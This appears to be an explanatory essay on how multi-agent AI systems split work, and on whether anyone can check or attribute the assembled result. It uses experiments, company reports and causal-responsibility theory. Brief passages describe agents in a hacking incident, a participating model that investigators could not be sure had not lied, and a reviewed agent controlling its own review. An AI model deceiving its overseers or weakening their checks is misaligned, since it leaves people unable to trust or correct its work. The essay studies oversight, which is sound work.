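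Xu and colleagues also had a program choose between the human's answer and the AI's according to how confident each was. On a larger set of 952 questions, the AI alone was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the best combination 69.3 per cent. The study had only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small. When the combination used people's answers from subtask delegation, accuracy was 69.2 per cent, so splitting the questions brought no measurable improvement.

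*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the supervision by field of expertise instead of dividing the task. The approach is for tasks that are hard to split and that no single expert can check from start to finish. The experts provide complementary labels, which rule out an answer without giving the right one. For example, a heart specialist might be able to say that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. Unlike a node in a tree, which sees only its part of the task, the specialist considers the whole case but answers for only part of it.

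### Doing the work and judging it

These experiments bear on two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether splitting a task helps people or models finish it, and the second is whether splitting helps anyone judge an existing result.

Splitting work helped most with finishing it when the whole was too big for one worker. GPT-3 couldn't read a novel in one go, so a summary built from parts was better than none. The million-step puzzle run also succeeded with tiny steps, though the researchers supplied the procedure. When one worker could take in the whole problem, splitting tended to make results worse. Claude was less accurate when it answered subquestions separately, and the members of the public in Xu and colleagues' study did better overall with whole questions. As models become able to read more at once, fewer tasks will need splitting because of their size. Developers may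 still split work for other reasons, such as to save time or to keep a user's mistaken suggestion away from the instances that look up the facts.

The experiments give more support to using local checks to reject a result than to approve one. A single bad step is enough to show that an argument fails, and Ought's judges found such steps in some arguments without reading the review. The claim may still be true, as 14 of the rejected claims were. Approval requires much more than a pass on each step. Every step of the argument about the Chinese film passed, and labellers could approve each summary in a tree that ended in a poor account of the book. To catch the problem in either case, the judges would have needed information from outside the step they were checking.

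It is also unclear how well these methods would work on harder material. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that the evidence for supervising a model's individual steps comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where steps often have verifiable answers. Open-ended work by agents often has no such answers, and the survey concludes that it is too early to rank the methods for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises two problems for research tasks that are hard to specify. The subtasks still require judgement, and existing methods can't combine answers that are uncertain and depend on one another. Ought avoided the second problem by counting each step as a pass or a fail, but the results then depended heavily on the pass mark it chose.

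Whether a group can vouch for its work may therefore depend less on how it split the task than on whether anyone can check the result. The relay players could submit an answer to Project Euler and learn at once whether it was right, even if none of them understood the whole program. The book summaries had no answer key, so two people each had to spend about 12 hours reading the book before anyone could rate the summaries.

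## Who sees the whole in today's multi-agent AI systems?

In the book-summary experiment, people who had read each book could judge the finished summary. Several companies now sell AI systems that divide work in a similar way, but people who request a report from one usually want to avoid the reading they would need to do to check it properly. How much of the whole anyone sees therefore depends heavily on the system's design.

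### A lead agent and its researchers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the research feature of Claude, the company's language model. A lead agent plans how to answer the user's question and saves the plan outside its context window (the text a model can take in at once). It then creates subagents, usually three to five, which search the web at the same time and send back condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether it needs more research. Finally, a citation agent reads the report and the documents to match claims with sources.

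Each subagent sees its own searches, and the lead agent sees mostly what the subagents pass on. The citation agent receives both the report and the documents, so it is best able to notice that a source doesn't support a claim. But its job is to add citations, and it can't cite a document that no subagent opened.

At first the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers then had the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. The Mexican engineers at the car maker had learned the same lesson about request forms.

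A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal test. It did best on questions that split into many separate searches, such as naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. However, Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times for agents in general. In a separate web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens, so the 90.2 per cent gain is partly due to higher token use.

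The engineers had another model score the finished reports for accuracy, completeness and the quality of their sources. Human testers still found problems the automated tests had missed, such as early versions' preference for content farms (websites written to rank high in search results) over academic papers and personal blogs. A report that relied on content farms could represent its sources faithfully and still be poor. Anthropic can learn from these tests how good the system is in general. For any particular report, the lead agent decides when the research is finished, and the user may be the first person to read it.

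Anthropic also recommends that subagents save long results as files and send the lead agent only a reference, because details get lost when everything passes through the lead agent. But the lead agent may then deliver material it hasn't read.

### One agent that keeps everything

A day before Anthropic's account appeared, Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, published seemingly opposite advice. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines asking for a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent, told to make a moving background with green pipes, builds one that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game. A third agent then has to combine the two.

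Sending both subagents the original request would prevent some of this, but the bird and the background could still come back in different visual styles because neither subagent could see what the other was drawing. As Yan puts it, "actions carry implicit decisions", and people who split the task can't settle all of them in advance. He therefore recommends a single agent that does everything in order, so that it can match the bird to the background it has already drawn.

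But a long task eventually fills the agent's context window. Yan suggests having a second model compress the history into key events and decisions, which he admits is hard to get right. The compressed history is a handoff between earlier and later stages of the agent's work, and whatever it leaves out is lost, like the "per day" in the leaflet.

Yan gave no measurements, and the two companies disagreed less than his title suggests. Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for several agents because it has fewer parts that can be done in parallel, and Yan accepted subagents that only answer questions. Agents editing the same program can easily make conflicting changes, while separate searches seldom conflict.

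### How Cognition's advice changed

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent systems had begun to work. Cognition still has one agent write the code, but other agents now advise that agent or review its work. Even when Devin wrote the code, the review agent caught an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of changes), and about 58 per cent of them were severe.

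The review agent worked best when it did not see the earlier conversation. Yan attributes this partly to models making worse decisions as their context grows, and a coding agent may have been working for hours. A reviewer that sees only the code can also question choices, such as an insecure design, that the coding agent accepted because the user asked for them. Shared context helps an agent write code that fits together, but it can make a reviewer less useful, which limits Yan's earlier rule about sharing it.

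A reviewer who hasn't seen the user's instructions can't tell whether the code does what the user wanted, so the coding agent, which knows more, decides which of the reviewer's complaints to act on. This stops the two from arguing endlessly, but it gives the agent under review some control over the review's effect. The two agents fix most bugs before a person opens the pull request. Like the US engineers whose coordinators repaired models before delivery, that person sees work that looks cleaner than it was at first.

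Yan doubts that using the same model twice creates much shared bias, because the agents have no egos and a model's training is "quite high-quality". The studies of correlated errors described earlier are a reason for more caution. His figures count the bugs the reviewer found, so they don't measure how many both agents missed.

Cognition has also released a version in which a managing Devin splits a larger task among other Devins. The managers tended to give overly detailed instructions despite having little context on the code, and they wrote as if the workers had information that only the managers had. By default, the workers also did not report discoveries that should have changed another agent's part of the task, much like the leaf that read about the hospital and was never asked about it. Yan says each problem took dedicated effort to reduce and that his team is still improving on all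 of them.

### A root that never reads the text

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) goes further than either company in keeping the whole away from the agent in charge. The system stores the user's text as a variable in a programming environment. The root model initially sees only a few details about the text, such as its length and a short opening passage. To learn more, it writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and sends them to other model instances. The environment also stores their answers as variables, and the root sees only a shortened version of anything its code prints.

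In principle, each of these instances can divide its own piece in the same way, but in most of the experiments they could not. When GPT-5 was the root, the instances ran the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows scores out of 100 for GPT-5.

| Task | Length in tokens | Model alone | Text as a variable, no other instances | Text as a variable, with other instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 (too long to fit) | 88.0 | 91.3 |
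| Classifying and counting entries in a list | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries that meet a condition | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

On the first task, nearly all the gain came from letting the model search the text with code. Handing pieces to other instances added only 3.3 points, because the answer to each question lies in a few documents. These handoffs helped much more on the other two tasks, where nearly every entry matters and the model would otherwise have to rely on keywords.

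Allowing more levels of division raised GPT-5's score on the pairs task to 76.0. But it lowered the score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, on the counting task from 48.0 with one level to 32.0 with three. Qwen3-Coder often made mistakes in its code, and each new level gave it more chances to make them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two other open models and found redundant calls, badly formatted answers and runaway token use.

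How the root splits a task also makes a large difference. On a set of hard reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent alone and 50.6 per cent as a recursive model. With hints about how to break the problems down, the recursive model solved 65.6 per cent. In mathematics, GPT-5.2 solved 26.0 per cent alone, while the recursive model solved 5.6 per cent without the hints and 32.0 per cent with them.

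A run ends when the root stores something in a variable called Final, which the system returns to the user. The root can use code to join hundreds of answers into a document longer than its own context window, then deliver it without having read it. The root could also write code to count the entries or look for contradictions, but the basic procedure doesn't require this. Zhang and colleagues say that guardrails for such systems remain "highly underexplored".

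| Design | What a worker reads | What the assembling agent reads | Check before delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | Its instructions and its own searches | The question, the plan and condensed findings | The lead agent judges whether the research is complete; a citation agent matches claims to sources |
| Cognition's single writer | The code changes, if it is the reviewer | The full history, or a compressed version | A reviewer looks for bugs; a person may read the pull request |
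| Recursive language model | The piece the root sends it | A description of the text and shortened results | Whatever checks the root writes for itself |

### Where multi-agent systems go wrong

MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent AI systems, sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: flaws in the system's design or the task's specification, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. It is based on seven multi-agent frameworks and more than 200 tasks.

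*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to agents that estimate probabilities together. One case was a failure of checking, in which agents worked in sequence and the later ones gave a confident probability without confirming that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Another was a failure of communication, in which agents criticised each other's answers until a correct minority gave way. A third case, in which agents drifted towards a midpoint, did not fit any single MAST category well.

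MAST was built from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep their own private context. Some MAST failures, such as losing the conversation history, depend on a shared process and don't arise there. Others get worse, such as a lead agent not asking for clarification when it should. New failures also appear, such as the lead never finding out that another agent has a capability it needs. One failure that occurs in both settings is that the lead delegates a task but doesn't integrate the result, so a component's good work never reaches the assembled output.

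Classifications like these help developers decide what to look for, but they are a poor guide to how often a system will fail. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for instance, examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer. It also allows several labels per run, because causes may interact in ways that a neat division of failures into percentages would hide.

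### What a coordinator adds

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, design and task. To isolate the effect of design, the study gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and maximum total number of reasoning rounds. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and reviewed the agents' results.

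| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | about 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | about 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | about 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Teams of agents did well at financial analysis because separate agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. Planning in Minecraft goes step by step, and dividing it mostly created needless work. To craft one item, a centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. Teams were 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average across all tasks and team designs.

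Anthropic's 90.2 per cent gain is compatible with this. Its system answered questions that split well into separate parts and could use more computation than a single agent, whereas Kim, Gu and colleagues limited the rounds and included tasks that split badly.

The paper reports that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra computing work the teams' coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers the teams give. On average, independent teams failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4 per cent for single agents. The amplification figure also didn't help to predict success once Kim, Gu and colleagues had taken other features of the teams into account.

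The table supports having an orchestrator that reviews the parts, since centralised teams beat independent ones on every task except command-line work. But the review rarely made a team better than a single agent that saw everything. Teams tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones will exceed that rate on more tasks. However, the researchers report that the ranking of designs stayed consistent on frontier models they hadn't used to fit their predictions.

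### Half a million lines in two days

In 2025, Anthropic called most programming a poor fit for multi-agent systems, but a year later a team it owned used one for a very large programming job. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. According to Willison's (2026) summary of the post, Sumner was tired of worrying about crashes, which he traced to Bun's mixture of automatic and manual memory management.

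The port covered 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising about 50 workflows. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software newsletter, describes some of the steps. Sumner split the translation among four working copies of the code, with 16 instances of Claude on each, so 64 were writing at once. To save time, he barred them from slow commands, including Rust's build tool. Every change went through two adversarial reviews, meant to find reasons to reject it, before an instance committed it. The instances finished translating in about two days.

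Every change had passed two local checks, but nothing compiled when the program was assembled. There were about 1,600 compiler errors, or roughly one for every 335 lines of the original. These errors don't show that the reviews were careless, because the instances couldn't run the compiler, and some errors came from circular dependencies between modules, which a reviewer who reads one change can easily miss. Claude then fixed the errors module by module in about 12 hours.

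So the compiler was the first thing to check the whole program. It checks every line and whether the parts refer to one another correctly, but not whether the program does what Bun is supposed to do. Because this is a port, anyone can test its behaviour by running the old and new versions on the same input, which isn't an option for most software. These tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and since the old version had bugs, matching it doesn't prove that the new one is right.

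The next check on the Rust version was its use in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which has run on it since 17 June 2026. Sumner reported that Claude Code started 10 per cent faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found a version of Bun newer than any official release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped the Rust version.

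A quiet release is good evidence that common operations work, because many people would have complained if they didn't. It is weaker evidence that the code has no security holes, which may cause no trouble until someone exploits them, or that it handles rare combinations of inputs. Claude Code is also only one product, and it may not use every part of Bun, which includes a package manager, a bundler and a test runner. Sumner works for the company that sells the model, so his account has the same limits as Anthropic's report on its own research system.

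The way to split the task was also unusually clear. The Zig code already divided Bun into files, and each file specified what its translation should do. Yan says that other large demonstrations, in which groups of agents built a web browser and a C compiler, all had a simple success criterion that a machine could verify. He thinks most real software has no such criterion.

### Can one person still check the result?

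If the translation was about as long as the original, an engineer reading 500 lines an hour would need about 1,070 hours, or 27 working weeks, to read all of it before approving it. The instances wrote more than 11,000 lines an hour, so keeping up with them would take 22 people reading day and night, and none of them would have read the whole translation.

More users will face a steady flow of smaller changes than half a million lines at once. Use of Devin grew about eightfold in six months among Cognition's largest corporate customers, which have usually been slow to adopt new technology. Yan says that heavy users become limited by the work around the agents, including planning and reviewing. Some have responded by having Devins manage other Devins, or by letting coding and review agents work back and forth. Both approaches reduce how much a person has to read, but they also leave that person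 seeing less of what happened.

The engineer could read a sample instead. Suppose the system made 10,000 changes and she reads 300 at random without finding a fault. If 1 per cent of the changes were faulty, a sample of that size would miss every faulty one only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300), so she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 100 has a fault she would recognise. But that could still leave almost 100 faulty changes, and one may be enough to cause a serious security problem.

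She would also be checking each change separately, so even if she read more of them, she could still miss a conflict between two changes or a feature that nobody assigned. To find those faults, she would have to spend some of her time testing the finished program against a list of requirements that someone wrote independently of the agents' plan.

The same applies to a research report. A user can open a few citations to check whether the cited claims match their sources. But the user would have to search independently to find what the subagents overlooked, and that could use up the time the system saves, which Anthropic's users say is up to days of work. A user who already knows the subject may spot a gap in minutes, but many people ask for a report because they don't know the subject.

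## Can a bad result be traced to the component that caused it?

Spot checks miss some faults. When one of these faults causes harm, developers need to know which component to repair, and whoever must explain the result needs to know what happened. Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step where a failed run went wrong.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the cause of a failed run for systems in which one agent acts at each step. A mistaken action is a *decisive error* if the run would have succeeded with that action corrected, every earlier step kept as it was, and the later steps allowed to adjust. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

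A lot depends on how much the later steps may change once a mistake is corrected, and the definition assumes that they become correct too. Taken literally, this means that correcting the first mistake would rescue almost any run, even one where the agents recovered from that mistake and failed because of another. In practice, the annotators looked for the most serious mistake, and the researchers admit that severity can be a matter of opinion.

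### Finding the agent and finding the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems. The other, Magentic-One, was designed by hand and has an orchestrator that directs specialists such as a web-browsing agent. Three experts read the logs and labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, because they often had to revisit websites to check whether information an agent hadn't found was there. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels and settled those cases by discussion.

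The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, look for the same agents and steps in three ways. It either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without access to the right answer to the original question.

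| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

No single method scored best on both agents and steps. Comparing the agents requires a view of the whole log, but the model had trouble picking out one step from so much text. Even the best score for steps was barely above chance, and all three methods scored nearly zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. Approximate answers were easier to get, and on the Magentic-One logs the whole-log method came within five steps of the experts' choice 43 per cent of the time.

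The methods were also more reliable in aggregate than on single cases. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the agent most often responsible for failures in Magentic-One. This helps a developer decide which agent to improve first, but it is much less useful to someone who has to explain one harmful result.

### What the log leaves out

The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. A log like that for the medicine leaflet would contain "dose 600 mg", "tablet 200 mg" and "three tablets three times a day". You could see that the dose had no time period, but you would need the orchestrator's instruction to know whether the dose instance had dropped the period or the orchestrator had never requested it.

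Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimated that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures from outputs alone. They built a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which was a single agent with separate modules for planning and using tools. Each trace includes the exact text each component received, its tool results, and a description of the system and its settings. An investigating agent based on GPT-4o could look up any of this before naming the component at fault. They then removed parts of the record to see how much each part helped.

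| What the investigating agent could see | Named the right component | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No record of what each component received | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Full traces therefore nearly doubled the rate of finding the right step, though the agent still got it wrong seven times in ten. These results also depend on the agent having the correct answer to the original task. Without it, the agent identified the right component 59 per cent of the time and the right step 26 per cent of the time.

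Mistakes early in a run can be especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, the agent identified the right step in only 8 per cent of cases when the failure began in the first third of the run, compared with 52 per cent when it began in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early error, such as a badly split task or a wrong assignment, may cause no visible trouble until much later. Orchestrators and planners caused between 18 and 29 per cent of failures, depending on the system.

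Chen and colleagues also let the investigating agent test its suspicions by rerunning the system from a suspect step, with the input changed to prevent the supposed mistake. This raised its success rate at finding the mistaken step from 30 to 33 per cent. The agent watched only the next three steps of each rerun, because the researchers had found that corrected runs often failed anyway for other reasons. That finding casts doubt on the idea of a decisive error, which assumes that correcting one step would have saved the run, since there may be no such step in a system that is badly designed throughout.

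The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well be better investigators, but even a better model can't recover an instruction that nobody saved. Keeping more records also means there is more to read. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators working with the research nonprofit reconstructed what some 1,200 OpenAI agents did in one hacking incident. But Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on a model that had taken part in the incident, and weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

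### How often experts disagree

All these accuracy figures depend on the experts' labels being correct. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that a failed run usually has a single true cause. They had three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently mark every step that helped cause the failure in each of 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent.

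Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas about how the agents should have approached the task. In one example, two analysts read the same log correctly but blamed different steps. One expected the agents to search the web first, and so considered their attempt to solve the problem with code the fatal mistake. The other thought starting with code was reasonable and blamed a later step.

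In and colleagues also argue that earlier benchmarks underrated models by marking a reasonable answer wrong whenever it differed from the one official label. They ran each model several times and ranked the steps by how often it selected them as the cause of the failure. They then scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the steps that most experts had marked were nearer the top. On the Magentic-One logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random rankings, so the models' rankings were clearly informative. But a ranking score isn't comparable with the percentage of correct answers on Who&When, so it doesn't show how much the earlier test underrated the models.

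The disagreement may also overstate how uncertain the main cause usually is. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so two of them might agree on the worst mistake and differ over which minor ones to include. The study by In and colleagues also deliberately gave them no shared view of what the agents should have done. Chen and colleagues, who gave their annotators a rule for choosing one step, measured agreement before any discussion at 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two studies measured agreement in different ways, but a shared rule may well make experts agree more, in which case some of their agreement would come from the rule.

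### Barrak's pipeline

Attribution is simpler if every intermediate answer is plainly right or wrong. To get such answers, Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, had three model instances answer each multiple-choice question in turn. A planner proposes an answer. An executor sees the question and the planner's answer, then gives its own. A critic sees the question and both answers, then gives the final answer.

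A stage makes a *repair* if it receives a wrong answer and outputs the right one. It does *harm* if it receives the right answer and outputs a wrong one. The *error origin* is the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired. The final answer can be wrong in four ways.

| Planner | Executor | Critic | Error origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Planner |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor |
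| Right | Right | Wrong | Critic |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Critic |

In the last row, the executor repaired the planner's mistake and the critic spoiled the answer again, so the planner is off the hook.

Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one part of the paper) on three sets of questions. He compared simple pipelines, where each stage passes on its output, with pipelines that used a structured handoff, where each stage had to answer in a consistent format that the next stage could evaluate. Accuracy rose with the structured handoff in 17 of the 24 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in two. The largest gain was on PythonIO, a set of 127 programming questions, where the accuracy of three Claude stages rose from 61.42 to 97.64 per cent. Three GPT-4o stages improved from 57.41 to 77.19 per cent on exam questions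 from AGIEval. The largest fall was 2.28 percentage points, which Barrak suggests happened because strict handoffs left later stages less freedom.

The handoffs probably did not cause the largest gain. Claude answered 53.54 per cent of the PythonIO questions correctly when it worked alone, but 96 per cent as the planner in the structured pipelines, before any handoff had taken place. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore have come from something else, perhaps the wording of the instructions or the required answer format.

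The best pipelines also barely beat the best single model. A pipeline of three Gemini stages answered three more questions correctly than Gemini alone on AGIEval (out of 263), two more on a logic test (out of 283), and the same number on PythonIO. Barrak puts the cost of the structured pipelines at two to three times that of single models, and they were much slower.

Records of repair and harm are useful but easy to misread. As executor, Claude made repairs in 10.01 per cent of cases and Gemini in 1.27 per cent. Barrak concludes that Gemini is a weak corrector, but Gemini may have made few repairs because it had less to repair. The rates appear to be shares of all cases, not only those with a mistake to repair. Claude followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner, in one of its three pipelines, while Gemini followed only Claude or another Gemini instance.

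Every stage in this pipeline saw the whole question and could ignore the previous answer and start again, so the pipeline mostly repeated the task rather than dividing it. The method would not work on the leaflet, because "dose 600 mg" is not an attempt at the final directions, so nobody can mark it right or wrong by comparing the two. Barrak acknowledges that his method depends on having the right answers, which users of a working system often don't have.

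### One failure, two culprits

Suppose a pipeline like Barrak's receives this question: a theatre has 12 rows of 15 seats and keeps 20 seats for its staff, so how many tickets can it sell? The right answer is 160. The planner miscalculates 12 × 15 as 170 and answers 150. The executor adopts that answer, and the critic approves it despite being instructed to check the arithmetic.

Under Barrak's rule, the error originates with the planner, because no component repaired its mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues would also choose the planner, since a correct multiplication would have saved the run and no earlier step went wrong. Chen and colleagues would choose the critic, because under their rule a mistake isn't decisive while a later component has the job of catching it. The run was still recoverable after the planner's mistake, but not after the critic approved 150.

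A correct answer from the planner would have prevented the failure, and so would a proper check by the critic. These facts are the same under each rule, but the rules differ in what they require of each component. Barrak's rule in effect requires later stages not to spoil a right answer, but doesn't require them to notice a wrong one. Chen and colleagues do require this of the critic, because catching mistakes was its role.

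If we change only the critic's instructions, so that its job is to put the answer into a polite sentence, it writes "The theatre can sell 150 tickets." Every number in the log is the same, but under the rule used by Chen and colleagues the fault now lies with the planner, because no later component was supposed to check its work.

The formal definition in Chen and colleagues' appendix picks out the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails, without mentioning duties. But a component that is writing a polite sentence could conceivably notice that 12 × 15 is 180 and correct an earlier mistake. If that counts as feasible, the run remains recoverable until the last component acts, and the last component is blamed for almost everything. To avoid this, an investigator has to decide which corrections the system could reasonably rely on, which again requires deciding what each component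 was supposed to do.

Tracing a bad result to a component therefore requires deciding what each component was responsible for. A developer can often manage without deciding this, because improving the planner and improving the critic are both worthwhile. It matters more when someone will be held to a standard. If a faulty crash model had slipped past one of the car maker's US coordinators, even a complete log of who sent what to whom would not have shown whether the coordinator or the Indian engineer had failed. The company had no agreed answer, because its US managers were largely unaware of the coordinators' filtering.

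### How much did each component matter?

We could ask how much each component contributed to a bad result, rather than look for a single one to blame. The but-for test of causation is poorly suited to this. If Mr B wins an election by 11 votes to 0, he would still have won without any one of those votes, so by this test no individual vote caused his victory.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by asking how much else would have to change before a given vote mattered. They define the degree of responsibility as

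1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this one. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides to make it 6–5, and then the remaining vote would be decisive. So k = 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result really is 6–5, no other change is needed, and each of the six people in the majority has a degree of 1. Anything that isn't a cause at all has a degree of 0.

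The degrees of the six voters in the close election add up to 6, so you can't treat them as shares and use them to divide a bill. In the theatre example, the planner, the executor and the critic all have a degree of 1, assuming each would have passed on a right answer if it had received one. The measure therefore doesn't settle the dispute between the planner and the critic.

Redundancy lowers each component's degree of responsibility. If three model instances vote on an answer and all make the same mistake, one other vote has to change before any given vote can alter the outcome, so each has a degree of 1/2. With eleven instances, it is 1/6. Chockler and Halpern note that a designer who wants a fault-tolerant system should make sure that no component has a high degree of responsibility for the outcome. That is sound engineering, but it means that when such a system fails, no single voter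 will have much responsibility for the failure. If one ambiguous instruction misled all eleven instances, though, the instruction has a degree of 1, because clearer wording would have changed every vote.

This degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of *blame*, which is the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected to bear, given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner without knowing which of their rifles has the only live bullet. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. One can also calculate blame from what a person *should* have known. A doctor who had never heard of a drug's well-documented side effect has no blame based on what he knew, but a good deal based on what he should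 have known. Choosing between these standards again means deciding what someone's duties were.

The formula is partly a matter of choice. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and considers others, such as 1/2^k, which would reduce each voter's responsibility in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32. He cites some evidence that people judge responsibility roughly as the original formula does, and later work suggesting that they also consider how many ways a vote could become decisive. The exact fractions therefore deserve less weight than the question of what else would have had to be different.

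### When the split itself is at fault

To calculate a degree of responsibility, an investigator must first write down a causal model, which is a list of the things that could have been different and how each affects the others. Halpern points out that nothing outside this list can be a cause. If a model of a forest fire includes lightning and a dropped match but not campfires, no calculation can show that a campfire started the fire.

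The obvious way to list the possible causes of a bad result in a multi-agent run is to take each component's answer from the log as one entry. Suppose that, in the medicine leaflet example, the answer format has room only for a number and a unit. The dose instance could not have added "per day", but it could have returned "200 mg". The writing instance would then have divided 200 by 200 and written "one tablet three times a day", which is correct. The outcome therefore depends on the dose instance's answer, and the instance's degree of responsibility is 1 because a false answer from it would have led to a correct leaflet.

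Halpern's later version of the theory can exclude this result. It ranks situations by how normal they are, considering both what usually happens and what rules and conventions require, and it ignores alternatives that are less normal than what actually happened. Misreporting a source is less normal than reporting it accurately, so the theory ignores the "200 mg" alternative. It also ignores the alternative in which the writing instance gets its division wrong and arrives at the right directions by luck. Every component then has a degree of 0, so nothing in the model counts as a cause of the patient taking three times the intended amount.

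The answer changes if the investigator adds the wording of the orchestrator's instruction to the list. If the instruction had requested both an amount and a period, the dose instance would have returned "600 mg a day" and the writing instance could have produced the right directions, so the instruction has a degree of 1. The measure can therefore identify a bad split, but only if someone includes the split among the things that could have been different. Halpern observes that disputes about causes are often disputes about which causal model to use, and his theory offers no way to settle those.

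A subtask that nobody assigned raises the same difficulty. Halpern discusses a patient who stays ill because his doctor fails to treat him. A hundred doctors could have, but we don't want to say that all hundred caused his illness. Halpern's solution is that a doctor normally treats only the patients assigned to her, so only the assigned doctor's failure counts as a cause. In the workshop example, the orchestrator never asked anyone to arrange the speakers' visas. By the same reasoning, no component's failure to arrange them counts as a cause, because none would normally have done so without being asked. The cause has to be the missing assignment, which wouldn't appear in a log of what the components did. To find it, an investigator would need the orchestrator's list of subtasks, which the system may not have saved.

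## Who should answer for the assembled result?

An investigator can't blame a component for a failure without knowing what it was supposed to do. Auditors and structural engineers settle much of this before work begins by naming one person who will answer for the result, however many others contribute.

### One opinion on many sets of accounts

An auditor who gives an opinion on a multinational company's accounts can rarely examine every subsidiary. Other firms often do some of that work because they know the local language, law and business better. Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), a named partner in the lead firm takes responsibility for the quality of the whole audit.

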